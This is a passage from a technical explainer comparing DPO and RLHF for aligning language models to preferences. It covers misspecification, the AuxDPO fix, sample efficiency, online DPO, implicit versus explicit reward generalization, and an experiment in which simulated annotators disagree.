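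The gap between the methods grows when some pairs are more common than others. In the next table, the share of comparisons between y2 and y3 varies, and the other two pairs split the rest evenly.

| Share of y2 against y3 | DPO's θ | Expected reward under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.43 | 1.11 |
| 65% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 90% | −0.60 | 0.76 |
| 99% | −0.95 | 0.60 |

Annotators prefer y2 to y3, and the policy can fit this preference only by lowering θ, which also makes y1 more probable. In the limit, DPO's condition becomes σ(θ) = σ(−1), so θ = −1. The policy then produces y1, the worst response, 67% of the time.

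RLHF stays at 0.33 in every row if it has learned the reward exactly, because its condition doesn't contain μ. With unlimited data, even rare comparisons determine y1's reward. With 1,000 labels and a share of 99%, only about ten labels would involve y1, and r̂ could be badly wrong. If annotators disagreed in a way that no reward fits, the choice of pairs would usually affect RLHF too.

RLHF does better here because its reward model can express rewards other than 0, θ and 2θ. If it were limited to those, it would fit the same θ as DPO, and the second stage would return DPO's policy, even when that policy prefers y1.

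### DPO as a projection

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes this problem geometrically. It treats a reward function as a point in a space with one dimension for each combination of prompt and response. The implicit rewards of the available policies form a surface in this space, with at most as many dimensions as the network has parameters. DPO projects the true reward onto this surface by finding the point that minimizes the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, summed over response pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears.

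If the true reward lies on the surface and the comparisons connect all the responses, the projection returns the true reward for any weights. If the true reward lies off the surface, the projection depends on the weights. In the one-parameter example, the surface is the line (0, θ, 2θ), and DPO can reach any θ between −1 and 2, depending on which pairs are compared.

Gopalan and colleagues construct a similar case with three responses, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1 and whose probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first usually wins, so DPO raises θ, which lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three. With β = λ = 1, DPO would give the best response 9% of the time and RLHF 66%. Expected reward under DPO would be 1.85, below the reference policy's 2. Under RLHF with the exact reward,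 expected reward can't fall below the reference policy's.

This failure can occur even with plentiful data, a good optimizer and full coverage, since the reference policy gives each response probability one third. The earlier coverage guarantee for DPO doesn't help, because it depends on a small error in the learned reward, and misspecification keeps this error large. However, the reversal depends on some pairs being more common than others. If the developer drew both responses independently from the uniform reference policy, all pairs would be equally common, and in this example DPO would move towards the best response, to θ = −0.43.

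### The AuxDPO repair

Gopalan and colleagues base their repair on what RLHF does when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference. In the example with φ, RLHF's solution is then approximately

θ = (1/β) · Cov(φ, r) / Var(φ) = 0.5/β,

with the covariance and variance computed over the reference policy's responses. For a real network, the gradients of the log-probabilities take the place of φ, and the formula becomes what reinforcement learning researchers call a natural gradient step.

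Many rewards lead to this solution, because any change to the rewards that is uncorrelated with φ under the reference policy leaves the covariance unchanged. Since y2 has the average value of φ, we can add any amount to its reward without changing the covariance. The rewards (0, 2, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1) therefore give the same θ, and (0, 0.5, 1) lies on DPO's line.

AuxDPO adds such a change, δ, to the implicit reward during training and fits it together with the policy. In the example, the fitted rewards are (0, βθ + δ, 2βθ). With βθ = 0.5 and δ = 1.5, they equal the true rewards, so they predict every pair correctly and the frequency of each pair no longer matters. The policy doesn't include δ.

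How well this works depends on β. With all pairs equally common and λ = β, the exact solutions of the example are as follows:

| β | θ under DPO | θ under AuxDPO | θ under RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 0.84 |

AuxDPO is closer to RLHF only in the first row. At β = 0.1, both direct methods produce y3 about 99% of the time, whereas RLHF produces it 62% of the time because it accounts for the fact that making y3 more likely would make y2 less likely. AuxDPO's guarantee holds only for sufficiently large β, and developers often use values of 0.1 or less.

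Applying AuxDPO to a language model requires another approximation. The loss has a vector δ, with one auxiliary number for each response in the dataset, and a penalty that keeps these numbers nearly uncorrelated with the gradients. Gopalan and colleagues note that a network usually has far more parameters than the dataset has pairs. The gradients of different responses are then probably linearly independent. If they are, only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. For large models, the implementation applies a soft penalty to each batch and keeps δ from shrinking to zero, so the theorem doesn't directly explain how AuxDPO behaves on them.

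AuxDPO's measured gains are still large. Gopalan and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The model answered 25.4% correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. It scored 31.7% after IPO and 32.6% after another variant of DPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro, with correct answers as the preferred responses, the model scored 46.6% after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO.

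A further experiment used smaller models with some parts frozen. AuxDPO's advantage was clear when only the last layer or a small adapter could change, which fits the theory, since such policies are the most restricted. But none of the comparisons includes RLHF, so they show that AuxDPO improves on DPO, but not that it reaches RLHF's solution.

### Which method wins under which mismatch

In the one-parameter example, the reward model could represent the true reward, but the policy class was too small. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers the other combinations. It assumes one true Bradley-Terry reward, unlimited data and exact optimization, and scores each policy by the KL-regularized objective for the true reward.

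| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy class contains the optimal policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO can be worse |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the optimum; RLHF can be worse |
| No | No, and both have the same limits | The methods tie, but online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one is more flexible | Either method can win |

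The example illustrates the third row if we swap the restrictions, so that the policy is unrestricted and the reward model can only assign rewards of 0, θ and 2θ. DPO then produces y2 67% of the time, which is optimal. For RLHF, fitting the reward model to equally common pairs gives θ = 0.43, and the policy trained on it produces y3 most often.

Online DPO has an advantage in the fourth row because it concentrates comparisons on responses the policy actually gives. If the example's policy supplied both responses in each round, and DPO fitted only that round's labels, θ would settle at about 0.29. The objective would be 1.054, compared with 1.051 for both DPO on uniform pairs and RLHF with an equally limited reward model. For the second row, however, Shi and colleagues give a case in which online DPO falls short of RLHF even with a sampling scheme designed to imitate RLHF's objective.

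Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last block and output layer. With the true reward and a weak policy, RLHF outperformed online DPO. With a weak reward model and a fully trainable policy, online DPO did better. RLHF also did worse when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being too weak. The results match the table, but RLHF's strong reward model was the classifier itself, so the comparison using it leaves out the errors of learning a reward from preferences.

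Shi and colleagues also use this table to interpret earlier studies, and one interpretation is doubtful. They attribute DPO's win over PPO in the sentiment experiment of Rafailov and colleagues to a weak reward model, but that can't explain why DPO also beat PPO trained on the true scores in the same experiment.

### Sparse rewards and limited data

Even if the reward model and the policy can each represent the function it must learn, the policy may need more data to learn its function. A reward model only has to score finished responses, but a policy generates one token at a time, so the probability it assigns to each token must reflect what is likely to follow.

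For example, suppose a response consists of an opening and an ending, and only the ending affects the reward. After opening A, the reference policy writes an ending worth 2 half of the time and one worth 0 otherwise. After opening B, every ending is worth 1. With β = 1, the value of opening A is log(½e² + ½) = 1.43, while that of B is 1. The optimal policy must therefore raise the odds of A against B by a factor of 1.54, although neither opening affects the reward. DPO has to learn this factor, which depends on both the reward and the reference policy's probabilities for each ending, while a reward model doesn't.

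Shi and colleagues use this difference to prove that the two methods need different amounts of data. In their task, a model writes two tokens, and d features describe each step. Only k of the first token's features affect the reward, where k is far smaller than d. Both methods are given the correct way to score the second token. The reward model can use an estimator that favors solutions with few nonzero weights, which keeps its mean squared error on the reward gaps in the data to at most order √(k log d / n) for n labels. The policy's target for the first token also includes the value of what follows, which can depend on all d features, so DPO's error is at least of order d/n.

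With d = 10,000, k = 10 and 100,000 labels, these expressions are 0.03 and 0.1, ignoring constants. With 10 million labels they are 0.003 and 0.001, and the comparison no longer favors the reward model, because DPO's bound falls faster as n grows. The theorem gives reward learning an advantage when n is well below d² / (k log d), which is about 1.1 million here. The advantage also requires a sparse reward and an estimator that exploits the sparsity.

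Shi and colleagues observed the same tendency on real preference data with between 1,000 and 9,000 labels. As the number of labels fell, a reward model built from GPT-2 Large predicted preferences better than the implicit reward of the same model trained with DPO.

### Why two stages can help without adding information

Training with a reward model and fresh samples often works better than DPO, although neither the reward model nor the samples add information about people's preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They first prove that the two methods have the same optimum when the reward model and the policy have the same limits, as in the fourth row of the table, and then look for an explanation in what the proof leaves out.

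The experiment used the DPO loss for both the offline and online methods to isolate the effect of the reward model. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new preference pair. GPT-4o judged the online version's summaries to be better. One online round also improved a policy already trained with DPO, although the reward model had learned from the same labels as that policy.

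Several possible explanations did not fit their results:

- Better control of the KL divergence can't be the whole story, since both versions used the same regularizer and the gap remained.
- If extra samples made optimization easier, more prompts should have helped. Nearly tripling the training set with new prompts barely changed the win rate.
- Reward models might benefit more from varied data. But an online round still improved the DPO policy when all the training pairs came from a single model.

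The reward model predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did. Swamy and colleagues compared three ways of computing a reward from the same network: a separate output layer, the sum of the token log-probabilities, and DPO's implicit reward, which also subtracts the reference policy's log-probabilities. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell in that order, and the results followed the same order when each reward was used to choose the best of many sampled summaries. Better generalization is therefore part of the explanation, but we still need to explain why networks with the same starting point and data generalize differently.

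One hypothesis is that judging a summary is simpler than writing a good one. Neural networks tend to find simple functions from limited data, so the first stage of RLHF would find a simple reward, and the second stage would consider only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. DPO searches all the policies the network can represent, so it would need more labels to find a good one.

This predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with summaries of only two words, where an online round improved the DPO policy's win rate by about one percentage point at most. Their second test used ROUGE-L as the reward, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one particular human summary. A judge would have to know that summary, and could then write it out. An online round didn't help there either, even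 though the policy still had room to improve, since a further pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly.

The tests support the hypothesis but don't rule out other explanations. Two-word summaries also leave far fewer responses outside the data, which would reduce any problem with coverage. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model can't infer the human summary for a new post, so its rankings may have been poor. The hypothesis also implies that the online advantage should vanish with unlimited labels, whereas the advantage would remain if the policy class were too small. When Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points, which fits both explanations.

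### Why implicit rewards generalize worse

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines why implicit reward models tend to generalize worse than explicit ones, especially on text unlike the training data, even when both share the same language model, data and loss. It looks for the cause in how each computes the reward. An explicit reward model scores the network's hidden representation of the text, while an implicit one uses the log-probabilities of the tokens.

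The paper's theory and experiments suggest that implicit reward models rely more on superficial token-level cues than explicit ones do. Suppose annotators prefer "The meeting is on Friday" to a sentence with the wrong date, and a test pair contains the paraphrase "They will meet on Friday." An explicit reward model can score the paraphrase well if its hidden representation is similar to the original sentence's. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of the particular words, so training on one wording may do little for another. The paper finds that implicit reward models often do worse than explicit ones when the wording shifts, and also on new examples of the same kind as the training data. It also reports evidence against alternative explanations for the gap.

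This explanation can hold even if both networks can represent the right reward, because two networks can fit the training pairs equally well and still generalize differently to new responses. For a developer, this difference has much the same effect as a policy class that is too small, because DPO's implicit reward differs from r̂ on the responses that matter.

### A test with annotators who disagree

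Most of this work assumes that everyone shares one reward. Shirali and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on pooled labels from annotators who want different things. They took pairs of chatbot responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and replaced the human labels with simulated ones. They simulated three equally common types of annotator, who preferred long, short or medium texts. Each type's reward depended only on the total number of tokens in the prompt and response. For each of 160,800 training pairs, they drew one type at random and sampled its choice from a Bradley-Terry model.

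They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on these labels, once as a reward model and once with DPO. Both runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices, here of rank 8, and leaves the original weights unchanged. On 17,104 test pairs, they checked how often the learned reward ranked the two responses in the same order as the average reward of the three types. The results are averages over five random seeds:

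| Training labels | Reward model | DPO's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| One random type per pair | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| Unanimous choices of all three types | 93.9% | 71.7% |

The second row uses the earlier method based on unanimous judgments, but with the choices on each pair resampled until all three types agreed.

The gap between the columns must come from how the two models represent and learn a reward. Random variation between runs can't explain it, since with pooled labels the worst reward model scored 85.4% and the best DPO run scored 68.8%. How the methods aggregate preferences can't explain it either, because without restrictions both would fit the same r̂. Changing the target to the average reward improved both by 4.3 points and left the gap at 22 points.

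The gap is much harder to attribute to the policy class alone. Shirali and colleagues used a uniform reference policy for DPO instead of the original Llama model. With a reward that depends only on length, the optimal policy for each prompt then gives equal probability to all responses of the same length, including random strings of tokens. Training would have to undo nearly everything the model had learned about text to reach such a policy, and a rank-8 adapter may be unable to represent it. But one pass over the data may also be too little training. DPO's starting point was worse too, because with a uniform reference the implicit reward already reflects Llama's word probabilities before training, whereas with Llama as the reference it would have started at zero for every response.

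The task also suits an explicit reward model, which can compute a text's length from its hidden representation, while a policy has to encode a preference for length in the probabilities of all the tokens. The gap might be smaller for preferences about content.

The experiment did not include RLHF's second stage, so 89.6% is the result for a reward model, not for a policy trained on it. In the one-parameter example, RLHF's policy ranked y3 above y2 even though the reward model was exactly right. A Llama policy with the same adapter and uniform reference could likewise fail to follow an accurate reward. Training such a policy on the fitted reward, and repeating the DPO run with the original Llama as the reference, would help separate these causes.
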